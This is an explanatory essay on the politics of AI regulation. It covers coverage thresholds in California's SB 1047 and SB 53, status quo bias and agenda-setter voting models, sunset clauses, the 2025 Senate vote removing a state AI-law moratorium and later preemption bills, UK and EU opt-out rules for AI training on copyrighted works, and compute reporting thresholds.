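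In that letter they argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, because small companies could also build dangerous models. A year earlier, the Chamber had told voters in its poll that SB 1047 would burden "small startup companies". The three groups said their position had not changed, and one can object to any threshold based on size. But a sponsor who raises a threshold to satisfy opponents like these may then face the opposite complaint.

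A convincing test would need the same legislators to vote on two texts that differed only in the threshold. California's legislature never did this for either bill. The bills' histories are consistent with a high threshold making a bill more acceptable, but equally consistent with companies and the governor caring mainly about what the bill required.

### What a sponsor gives up

Critics say that sponsors who narrow a bill win support by leaving dangerous developers out. Cedar is the clearest example because its model performs as well as one that SB 53 covers. The July text of SB 53 partly supports this criticism. It stated that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and suggested that the legislature might then need to pass another law.

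Defenders can reply that a narrow law covers more developers than a broad bill that fails. A hypothetical bill that covers ten developers and has a 30 per cent chance of becoming law would cover three on average. A narrower version that covers six and has a 60 per cent chance would cover 3.6. If the two versions impose the same duties and the sponsor wants to cover as many developers as possible, the sponsor should accept the narrower one.

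The broad bill can become the better choice if the four exempt developers are riskier than the rest. If each of them counts twice as much as each of the other six, the broad bill covers a weighted total of 14, and its expected coverage, given its chance of passing, is 4.2. A sponsor also has to guess each bill's chance of passing, and California's record is of little help in estimating it.

The final version of SB 53 covered fewer companies. It also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty, which weakened the law even for a company like Alder that every version covered. A sponsor who had to choose between raising the threshold and weakening the duties would want to know which concession opponents valued more. Opponents in California received both, so the sponsor may have conceded more than necessary.

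## Defaults and expiry dates: what happens if nobody acts

The reversion point, the policy that applies if an AI bill fails, can affect support for the bill in two ways. People may favour a policy simply because it is the current one, and they may accept a bill they don't much like because the alternative is worse.

The experiments on these effects concern ballot measures and economic policy, so they apply to AI rules only by analogy. The evidence about AI rules comes mainly from one 2025 federal proposal to pause US states' AI laws and from later attempts to revive it.

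### Attachment to current policy

Barber and colleagues (2017), in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, varied which side of a ballot measure the text presented as the status quo. The wording moved the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the least informed voters shifted most. An effect of that size could reverse a close result by cutting a measure's support from 52 per cent to between 44 and 47 per cent.

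Few voters know the details of AI rules, so this kind of wording could matter for them too. Suppose a state's reporting duty for AI developers is about to expire. The ballot could ask whether to "continue" the duty for another five years, or it could ask whether to "adopt" it for that period. Developers would have the same obligations either way, but only "continue" presents the duty as current policy.

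Politicians seem to be at least as attached to current policy as voters are. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one task, 377 of them chose between an economic plan with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent budget deficit, and another with 5 per cent growth and a 5 per cent deficit. The researchers randomly chose which plan to present as the status quo. They gave the same task to 4,375 citizens, and *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* gives the share who chose the status quo plan.

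| Country | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 64% | 65% |
| Canada | 76% | 60% |
| Israel | 67% | 64% |
| All three | 67% | 64% |

Politicians were much more likely to choose a plan when it was labelled the status quo. When the 3 per cent plan had that label, 69 per cent chose it. When the 5 per cent plan had the label, 66 per cent chose the 5 per cent plan and 34 per cent chose the 3 per cent plan. The label therefore changed politicians' support for the 3 per cent plan by 35 points. Among citizens, the difference was 28 points.

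According to the article's abstract, politicians adhere more to the status quo than citizens do, but the overall gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Only Canada had a clear gap, and that result comes from a sample of 74 politicians. The sample also overrepresented the New Democratic Party, which supplied 59 per cent of the federal members interviewed but held only a third of the seats.

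A bill on AI would probably not produce a 35-point effect. The politicians were judging invented plans in a private interview, without party instructions or pressure from lobbyists. Many may have had no strong preference between the plans, so the label gave them an easy reason to choose one. Legislators who already hold a firm view on an AI bill have less need for such a reason.

Another task in the same project suggests why a starting point matters. The researchers asked 154 politicians to choose between a certain and a risky response to a disease outbreak. When the outcomes were described as gains, 41 per cent chose the risky option, compared with 80 per cent when the same outcomes were described as losses. People judge gains and losses by comparison with something, and current policy is an obvious choice. Ending an existing reporting duty may therefore look like the loss of a protection,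 even to someone who would not have campaigned to introduce it.

### How the reversion point limits what can pass

Even legislators with no attachment to current policy have to compare a bill with the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this comparison in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their agenda-setter model, one person or committee makes a proposal, and voters can only accept it or keep the reversion point.

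The model places policies on a line. For AI rules, the line could run from 0, meaning no rule, to 10, the strictest rule anyone proposes. Each legislator has an ideal point *m* and prefers policies closer to it. The legislator accepts proposal *x* over reversion point *q* when

$$|x-m| \le |q-m|$$

Suppose five legislators have ideal points of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and a sponsor proposes a rule with a strictness of 6. The table shows how they would vote if there were no existing rule and if there were already a modest rule with a strictness of 3. A legislator who finds the two options equally good votes yes.

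| Ideal point | Distance to the bill | Distance to no rule | Vote if there is no rule | Distance to the modest rule | Vote if the modest rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | No | 2 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes | 1 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | Yes | 6 | Yes |

The bill passes 4 to 1 if there is no rule and fails 3 to 2 if the modest rule exists. The legislators' ideal points are the same in both cases. When there is no rule, two legislators vote for the bill only because the status quo is no better for them, but they prefer the modest rule to the bill.

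The legislator in the middle, with an ideal point of 4, decides the result. Without an existing rule, this legislator accepts anything from 0 to 8, because 0 and 8 are equally far from 4. With the modest rule in place, the range shrinks to between 3 and 5. A sponsor who wants a strictness of 9 could therefore get 8 if there is no existing rule, but only 5 if the modest rule is already in place.

Attachment to current policy further narrows the range of acceptable proposals. If the middle legislator supports a change only when it brings policy at least one point closer to their ideal, the range without a rule is 1 to 7. With the modest rule in place, the only acceptable proposal is exactly 4.

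A company that fears strict regulation could therefore gain from supporting a mild law early. Now that California has SB 53, advocates of a stricter bill must persuade legislators that disclosure is not enough, whereas advocates of SB 1047 only had to persuade them that it was better than having no such law.

However, a modest rule can also change what legislators want. If developers' reports revealed serious incidents, the middle legislator's ideal point might move from 4 to 6. With the modest rule in place, this legislator would accept anything from 3 to 9, including rules stricter than any that could have passed at the start. Whether a modest rule helps or hinders a stricter one depends on how much people learn from it, which is outside the model.

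The model can also explain how a governor might veto a bill that passes easily. Suppose the governor's ideal point is 2 and there is no existing rule. The governor accepts anything from 0 to 4, while the middle legislator accepts anything from 0 to 8. A bill with a strictness of 6 would pass the legislature, but the governor would veto it. Unless the legislature has the votes to override a veto, the sponsor has to stay between 0 and 4, the range that both accept.

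Romer and Rosenthal later found support for the model in Oregon, where voters approved or rejected the budgets of local school districts. Spending tended to be higher in districts where a rejection would have left too little money to keep the schools open. Legislatures are more complicated than these referendums because members can amend bills and trade votes. AI bills also differ in more than strictness, so a legislator might accept a lower coverage threshold in return for a smaller fine.

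### Expiry dates as defaults about the future

With a sunset clause, a rule's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it. Sponsors often hope the clause will persuade doubters, but it should persuade only some of them. A legislator who is sure that a rule does harm every year will prefer two years of it to ten, but will still prefer none. An end date is more likely to persuade someone who doesn't know whether the rule will work.

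Suppose a legislator thinks an AI rule is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 4 points a year or a net harm of 6. The expected loss is 1 point a year, or 10 points over ten years if nobody can repeal the rule. If the rule expires after two years, the expected loss over that period is 2 points. If the legislature then renews the rule only if it has worked, there is a 50 per cent chance of another eight years at 4 points each, which is worth 16 points on average. The temporary rule therefore has an expected value of 14 points, and the legislator should vote for it.

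The calculation assumes that two years are enough to judge the rule. They may not be enough for a rule against rare disasters, because two years without a disaster could mean that the rule works or that none would have happened anyway. The calculation also assumes that the legislature would struggle to repeal a permanent rule that had failed. If repeal were easy, the end date would add little.

Some evidence suggests that temporary measures pass more easily. *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) studied the US Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that bills with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. But sponsors decide which bills to make temporary, so it is hard to be sure that the clause itself caused the difference. The ten-year limit on the 1994 federal assault weapons ban may have helped it pass. The House approved the ban by only 216 votes to 214, so a handful of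 members who wanted an end date could have decided the result.

Congress let that ban lapse in 2004, but many other temporary measures have survived. The Patriot Act of 2001 set a 2005 expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, is a closer parallel to the AI proposal. Congress renewed the bar several times, once after a gap of about a year, and made it permanent in 2016. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they show that an end date is a poor guide to how long a measure will last.

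Experiments by Sheffer and colleagues may help explain why. They asked politicians and citizens whether to extend a small-business loan programme that was about to end. The government had invested $500 million in it five years earlier, and its returns had fallen either $50 million or $200 million short of the plan. Officials wanted another $100 million to extend it for a year, and predicted that the extension would recover all the money. Of the 382 politicians, 84 per cent voted to extend the programme, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The size of the shortfall made no clear difference.

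The officials' optimistic forecast made the extension attractive, so the high figures aren't proof that politicians will renew any failing programme. But agencies that run temporary programmes often want to keep them, and a legislature deciding on a renewal may hear a similar forecast.

A rule with an expiry date is current policy until that date, so attachment to the status quo gives its supporters an advantage. Its opponents also have an advantage, because the law ends the rule if nobody acts. If the legislature runs out of time, the rule can lapse even though most members would have voted to keep it.

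End dates matter more for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes quickly. If better algorithms keep doubling what developers get from the same compute every nine months, developers will get 16 times as much after three years and about 10,000 times as much after ten. Nobody knows whether that rate will hold for a decade, but a legislator asked to set a ten-year policy has to allow for the possibility.

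### The 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a fixed-term ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have been a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government blocks rules made by a lower one. Its sponsors put it in the year's main budget bill, so members who wanted the rest of the bill had a reason to accept it.

The terms changed several times. The House approved a direct ten-year ban. The Senate's Byrd Rule restricts non-budget policies in budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. His version also called the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to the law blog Inside Privacy, although it still lasted ten years.

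Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that this version would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise with a shorter period and more exemptions.

| Version | Length | How it would have restrained states | Exemptions for child safety and likeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Ten years | Direct ban | No specific exemptions | Passed the House |
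| First Senate version | Ten years | Condition for broadband money | No specific exemptions | Senate removed it from the bill |
| Cruz-Blackburn deal | Five years | Condition for broadband money | Yes | Never had its own vote |

Laws on likeness protect people against unauthorised copies of their voice or appearance. They matter in Tennessee because of its music industry.

The funding condition changed the default for states. The House version barred them from keeping their AI laws in force, while the Senate versions let them do so if they gave up the money. The amount at stake was disputed. Inside Privacy describes the condition as applying to "additional" broadband funding, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the committee, said it put $42 billion at risk. A state that believed Cantwell would have seen little difference between the condition and a ban.

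The proposal met unusually broad opposition. According to Inside Privacy, its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states. Voters also opposed the ten-year ban by roughly three to one in a May 2025 survey that YouGov conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The result doesn't show whether they would have reacted differently to a five-year ban with exemptions for child safety.

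The compromise collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the pause, and the Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against.

### Why 99 to 1 does not measure support for five years

Senators chose between a ten-year moratorium and none, and never voted on the five-year version. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* describes the vote as striking a five-year pause, but the Senate Commerce Committee's own statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, says the amendment removed a ten-year moratorium.

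The agenda-setter model shows how senators with different positions could have cast the same vote. Suppose senators cared only about the length of the pause, and the reversion point was no pause. A senator whose ideal was three years would reject a ten-year pause, because it is seven years too long and no pause is only three years too short. The same senator would accept a five-year pause, which is two years too long. In general, senators with an ideal of five years or more would accept the ten-year pause, and those with an ideal of two and a half years or more would accept the five-year one. Senators between those values would vote to remove the ten-year pause but accept the five-year one.

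The vote does not reliably show what senators thought of a ten-year pause. Cruz had led the effort to pass the pause, yet he was among the 99 who voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed and the provision was certain to lose, voting for it would only have put its supporters on record as holding an unpopular position. Some of the other 98 senators may have voted to remove it for the same reason.

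The five-year version might still have failed. Blackburn negotiated it herself and then abandoned it, saying the text would not do enough to protect children. That is an objection to the exemptions, and it would apply to a pause of any length. A state law would also lose its exemption if it placed an undue burden on AI systems, and technology companies could have used that condition to challenge many of the laws that the exemptions seemed to save.

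Many opponents may have objected to the pause mainly because no federal rules would replace the state laws. In areas where only states had acted, AI developers would have had no specific duties during the pause. After the vote, Cantwell said Congress could now work on a federal framework that still protected consumers. Senators who shared her view might have accepted a longer pause with federal rules but rejected a shorter one without them.

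### Later attempts, up to December 2026

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, through the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in early December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules. It therefore had the same weakness as the pause the Senate removed in July.

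President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, which revived in another form the funding condition that had failed in the Senate.

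An executive order takes effect unless a court or Congress stops it, whereas a bill has no effect unless Congress passes it. But an order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to preempt state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that would treat some of these laws as preempted if they conflicted with federal regulation.

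In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal rules with a shorter freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have preempted state laws for three years. Both changes moved towards the position of the 2025 pause's critics.

State lawmakers continued to oppose the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against it because they feared that technology companies would use it in court to attack state laws. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had proposed his own AI safety bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he repeated his objection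 to a three-year bar at a panel in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Many state lawmakers would probably object to a bar of any length because they are defending their own powers, so their letter is weak evidence of how members of Congress would react to a three-year bar compared with a five- or ten-year one. No chamber has voted on the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill limits preemption to the areas it governs. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in three of these areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. They could still protect minors and regulate how businesses and the public use AI.

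In November, Trahan proposed a further change, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes as "floor preemption". The federal act would override only those state laws that give less protection than it does.

In the agenda-setter model, a federal floor, which lets states keep stricter laws, could win votes. Suppose the federal act has a strictness of 2, one state already has a law with a strictness of 3, and another state has no law. Each state's member of Congress has an ideal point of 4 and cares only about the rules that apply at home. If the act replaces all state laws, the member from the state without a law gains because policy there moves from 0 to 2, but the other member loses because policy moves from 3 to 2. With a floor, the stricter state keeps its law, so its member has no reason to vote against the act.

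But a floor could reduce companies' support for the bill, because it leaves them with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan might go ahead without him.

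By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January they can decide which bills reach the floor. The National Governors Association had asked Congress for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Yet neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

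Meanwhile, the reversion point keeps changing as states pass their own AI laws. CCIA counted 131 in 2025 alone. As this continues, more members of Congress will compare a federal bill with a law their state already has, rather than with no law. A weak federal act that replaced those laws would become harder to pass each year, while one that set a floor would not face the same difficulty.

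## Opt-out and opt-in rules

The default in an opt-out or opt-in rule applies only to people who don't respond, whereas the reversion point applies to everyone when a legislature rejects a bill. Suppose a government wants to let AI developers train on published novels. If a novelist never responds, developers may use her books under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule.

Opt-out rules tend to get more people to take part than opt-in rules, but people often like them less. Both claims come from experiments on subjects such as organ donation, saving and food, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The evidence from AI policy comes mainly from one dispute over a British plan to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected.

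### Why opt-out rules raise participation

One reason is that leaving takes effort. The novelist has to learn that the rule exists, find out how to object and list her books. She may never get round to it, even if she would rather not take part. People may also read the default as advice, because they assume that officials recommend it or that most others choose it. Finally, people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they often measure both from the default. An employee enrolled in a pension plan may think of leaving as losing retirement income, while one who isn't enrolled may think of joining as losing part of her salary.

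Participation is therefore a poor measure of consent. Suppose 40 out of 100 novelists are willing to let developers use their books. An opt-out rule would include 75 novelists rather than 40 if 35 of the unwilling ones never got round to objecting. An opt-in rule would include only 25 if 15 of the willing ones never sent in the form.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A Columbia Business School summary puts the advantage of preselecting one of two options at 27 per cent. This matches a gap of about 27 percentage points, such as 64 per cent participation under an opt-out rule and 37 per cent under an opt-in rule.

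The results varied widely, however. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) points out that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one, and that real differences between the studies, rather than chance, explained 98 per cent of the variation. It is also unclear which mechanism matters most. Lemken's *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* reports that Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because the original studies had not investigated this.

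The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If 20 teams test a default that does nothing and only the two with the largest measured effects publish, readers will conclude that it works.

Researchers disagree about how much publication bias has distorted the evidence on nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter a choice, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Defaults and reminders are both nudges. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected this average for missing studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their estimate as 0.04 and reports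 that another team's was roughly zero. In a choice between two options, an effect of 0.43 is a gap of about 17 percentage points, and 0.04 is a gap of less than two.

Data Colada objected that an average of such different studies means little, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Maier and colleagues had accepted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is near zero, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. The dispute has since spread to climate policy, where *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) made a similar correction.

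The corrected averages mix defaults with other nudges, so they do not show that defaults fail. But the same bias could have inflated the figure of 0.68. An opt-out rule will probably raise participation where objecting takes effort, but a drafter shouldn't count on a 27-point increase.

### Opt-in compared with improved opt-outs

Support for opt-out rules varies between surveys. Yan and Yates (2019), in *Improving acceptability of nudges*, cite three surveys in which 33 per cent, 43 per cent and around 70 per cent of Americans supported opt-out organ donation. They also cite a Swedish survey in which 63 per cent supported it and 79 per cent found it intrusive. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 per cent both supported it and found it intrusive.

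Yan and Yates then tested whether a better opt-out could be as acceptable as an opt-in. They recruited about 600 Americans online for each of three policies: organ donation, retirement saving through an employer, and a fee to offset the carbon emissions of flights. Each person read about an opt-in or one of three opt-outs. The first opt-out came with an explanation of its aim, its expected effect and the right to leave. The second stressed only how easy it was to leave, and the third came with information about the subject, such as how organ donation works. The table shows how acceptable people found each version on a scale from 1 to 5.

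| Policy | Opt-in | Opt-out with its aim explained | Opt-out with easy exit stressed | Opt-out with information on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 4.27 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Carbon offsets | 3.44 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Retirement saving | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.84 | 3.77 |

For organ donation, every opt-out scored about a point lower than the opt-in. People expected the opt-outs to be more effective (4.2 to 4.3, compared with 3.4 for the opt-in), but they also found them much more coercive, which seems to have mattered more. For retirement saving, the opt-outs were nearly as acceptable as the opt-in, perhaps because the people who gave up money would later benefit.

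Telling people that opting out was easy did not fully convince them. Those who read that they could refuse organ donation through an online registry still rated the effort at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for staying out under an opt-in rule.

The experiment did not include a plain opt-out, so it can't show how much any of the three improvements helped. The respondents were Americans, who were used to opting in to these programmes, and Yan and Yates acknowledge that an opt-out might be more acceptable where it is already the norm.

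### What makes an opt-out acceptable

For the German study *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers (2023) surveyed 451 adults and analysed 409 responses. Participants rated five nudges, four of them defaults, and then a redesigned version of each that the researchers expected them to like more.

| Original nudge | Change | Effect on acceptance |
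|---|---|---|
| Diners get a vegetarian menu and must fetch the other menu from the counter | Vegetarian dishes appear on the first pages of the menu | Rose |
| An online shop fills the basket with climate-friendly groceries | The shop first asks whether customers want this | Rose |
| A menu shows low-calorie side dishes in bold (not a default) | The menu lists calories | Rose slightly |
| Guests at a buffet must ask for butter | Guests no longer have to ask | No clear change |
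| Dairy products include a donation that shoppers can cancel with a coupon | The shop asks at the checkout whether they want to donate | No clear change |

The menu change had the largest effect. Full acceptance rose from 20 to 45 per cent, and full rejection fell from 22 to about 9 per cent. Diners could order the same dishes in both versions, but in the second they no longer had to walk to the counter for meat.

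These gains may be overestimated, because respondents always saw the original first and could compare the new version with it. Some changes also weakened or removed the default. A shop that asks customers what they want before filling the basket no longer relies on their silence, so it may sell fewer climate-friendly groceries.

How intrusive people found a nudge predicted their acceptance of it better than anything else the researchers measured. For the original vegetarian menu, the odds of a higher acceptance rating were 79 per cent lower among people who found it one standard deviation more intrusive. This is a correlation, so people who disliked a nudge for other reasons may then have called it intrusive.

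People also tended to accept nudges that they expected to work. The dairy donation was the exception, as people accepted it less the more effective they thought it would be. Lemken and colleagues link this to a dislike of defaults that take people's money without their explicit consent. Creators could object to an AI training rule for the same reason, because their work has market value.

Support also depends on whether people agree with a rule's aim. Yan and Yates cite research in which people tended to favour an opt-out when its default matched their political values. Making it easier to opt out should therefore raise support more among people who agree with a rule's aim but feel trapped by the rule than among people who reject the aim. A novelist who thinks nobody should train AI on novels would probably oppose even an opt-out that took ten seconds to use.

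### The Dutch organ donor law

People can also protest against an opt-out rule by opting out. After the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill in 2016 to make adults organ donors unless they objected, more people than usual registered as non-donors. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) report that the rate of new refusals slowly returned to its earlier level. They thought the opt-out would probably increase consent in the long run, but that it would have been better to avoid the backlash.

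Even a short backlash can have a lasting effect, because refusals stay in force unless people withdraw them. If 1,000 people usually register a refusal each month and 10,000 do so in the month of the vote, the rate may return to 1,000 the next month, but the 9,000 extra refusals remain. Similarly, if a dispute over AI training led thousands of creators to block developers, many might leave the block in place after losing interest.

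### The British plan for AI training

In December 2024 the UK government asked for views on copyright and AI. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that developers need a licence to copy protected works in the UK for commercial AI training. The existing law is an opt-in rule because a creator who does nothing has not given permission.

The government offered four options and said it preferred option 3. The table shows support for each, first among online replies and then with email replies included.

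| Option | If a creator does nothing | Online replies | Online and email replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No change | Developers need a licence, with limited exceptions | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Stronger copyright | Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Broad exception | Developers may use the work, and the creator cannot opt out | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3: Exception with opt-out | Developers may use the work | 3% | 3% |

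Options 2 and 3 were exceptions for data mining, the use of automated tools to find patterns in large amounts of data. Option 3 covered only works that developers could access lawfully, such as pages freely available online. It let creators opt out by marking their works in a form that software can read.

The dispute soon reached Parliament, where the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government by adding copyright provisions to a data bill, and the House of Commons rejected them. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* calls this "drawn-out parliamentary 'ping-pong'". These votes don't directly measure support for the opt-out, because peers were voting on their own provisions, not option 3. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) reports that the houses eventually compromised, and that the government agreed to publish an economic impact assessment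 and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026.

In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preference for option 3, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). However, ministers did not rule out an opt-out, and the law firm Osborne Clarke concluded that all options were still open.

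### Why support for licensing was both 88 and 81 per cent

The two figures for option 1 cover different groups of replies. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covers only the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online survey, 88 per cent of whom chose option 1. The March report also includes the preferences officials could find in 1,410 emails, which lowered the figure to 81 per cent.

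If both percentages include replies without a stated preference, about 9,330 replies favoured option 1, of which about 8,900 were submitted online and 430 by email. Those 430 were only 31 per cent of the emails. The other email writers did not necessarily want an opt-out, because some named no option and support for option 3 stayed at 3 per cent. Many supporters of option 1 also wanted to keep the existing copyright law and enforce it better, which put them close to the supporters of option 0. Together, options 0 and 1 had 95 per cent of the online replies and 91 per cent of all replies.

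The respondents were self-selected and most had a stake in copyright, so these figures don't measure British public opinion. Over 3,000 replies used or adapted campaigners' template text, but even if 3,000 of the online replies were templates favouring option 1, about 83 per cent of the other online replies would still have favoured it. Most respondents in the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3.

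A representative poll could show how much of the wider public shares the creators' view if it described both the existing licensing rule and the proposed exception and asked people which they preferred.

### Two objections to the opt-out

Under existing law, a developer that wants to use a song has to find its owners and ask, but option 3 would let the developer use it unless the owners had already said no. Many creators objected to having to opt out at all. The trade body UK Music argued that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The Motion Picture Association said that rights holders would have to protect themselves, though not all of them had the resources to do so.

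Critics also objected that creators could not opt out effectively. The Creators' Rights Alliance called the task "significantly burdensome" for individuals and, for large numbers of works, "impossible". A photographer can put a notice on her own website, but a newspaper or a fan may have posted the same picture elsewhere. A song may have a composer, a lyricist and a record producer, and it was unclear what would happen if only one of them opted out.

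Better technology could resolve the second objection without resolving the first. Suppose the government ran a free registry where creators could protect all their works with one click, and every developer obeyed it. Opting out would then be easy, but UK Music's objection would be just as strong, because developers could still use the work of a poet who had never heard of the registry.

An easier opt-out could also reduce developers' support for the plan. Several of them opposed option 3 because they expected so many creators to opt out that the exception would achieve little. Many creators feared that opting out would be so hard that developers could use nearly everything. The government considered both outcomes possible. The effect would be close to that of existing law if most creators opted out, and close to that of option 2 if few did. Much of the exception's practical effect would therefore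 have depended on the opt-out procedure.

Developers and creators also disagreed about how opt-outs should work. Many developers favoured signals attached to a particular website, such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should not collect. They wanted an opt-out to apply only at the time they acquired the data. OpenAI warned that otherwise it would have to check for new objections before each training run. Many rights holders wanted one objection to cover every copy of a work, wherever a developer found it.

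Even an opt-out that worked perfectly would have had limited reach, because copyright law applies country by country and developers train most large models outside the UK. The Startup Coalition, which represents British startups, said developers would train on British works whether or not the owners opted out.

### The European Union's opt-out

The European Union (EU) passed a similar rule in 2019. Under its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The directive has a separate exception for scientific research. When the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, an organisation that compiles datasets for AI training, courts in Hamburg held that the opt-out exception can cover copying to assemble such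 a dataset.

The British plan closely followed the EU rule, though the government promised creators more certainty about which opt-outs would count. The plan's poor reception therefore probably had more to do with timing than with the details. EU lawmakers acted more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few novelists or illustrators had reason to think a clause on data mining would affect their income. By the time the UK held its consultation, they could see AI systems producing work that competed with theirs.

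The EU and UK also have different reversion points, the rules that stay in force if lawmakers can't agree on a change. In the EU, developers may keep using works whose owners have not opted out. In the UK, the licensing requirement remains, so opponents of option 3 only had to prevent a change.

The EU rule shows that a legislature can pass an opt-out for AI training, but it is not evidence that creators accept one. Some British rights holders said they would prefer American law because they expected courts there to give developers less freedom. It is also unclear which ways of opting out count under the EU rule. If courts accept only a few technical formats, a creator who objects in plain words on her website may not have opted out.

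## Compute reporting rules, setting by setting

The United States and the European Union (EU) have both required AI developers to report large training runs, but with different settings. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and imposes heavier duties on developers whose models exceed it.

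The table compares the two. The American column combines the order with the detailed rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024.

| Setting | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10²⁵ operations |
| Separate threshold for computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Frequency | Every quarter | Once per model, within two weeks |
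| Way to contest coverage | None | The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Further duties | Answer the government's questions | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
| Publicity | Answers stay confidential | The Commission publishes a list of covered models |
| Who may change the number | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission |

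### The American order and the proposed rule

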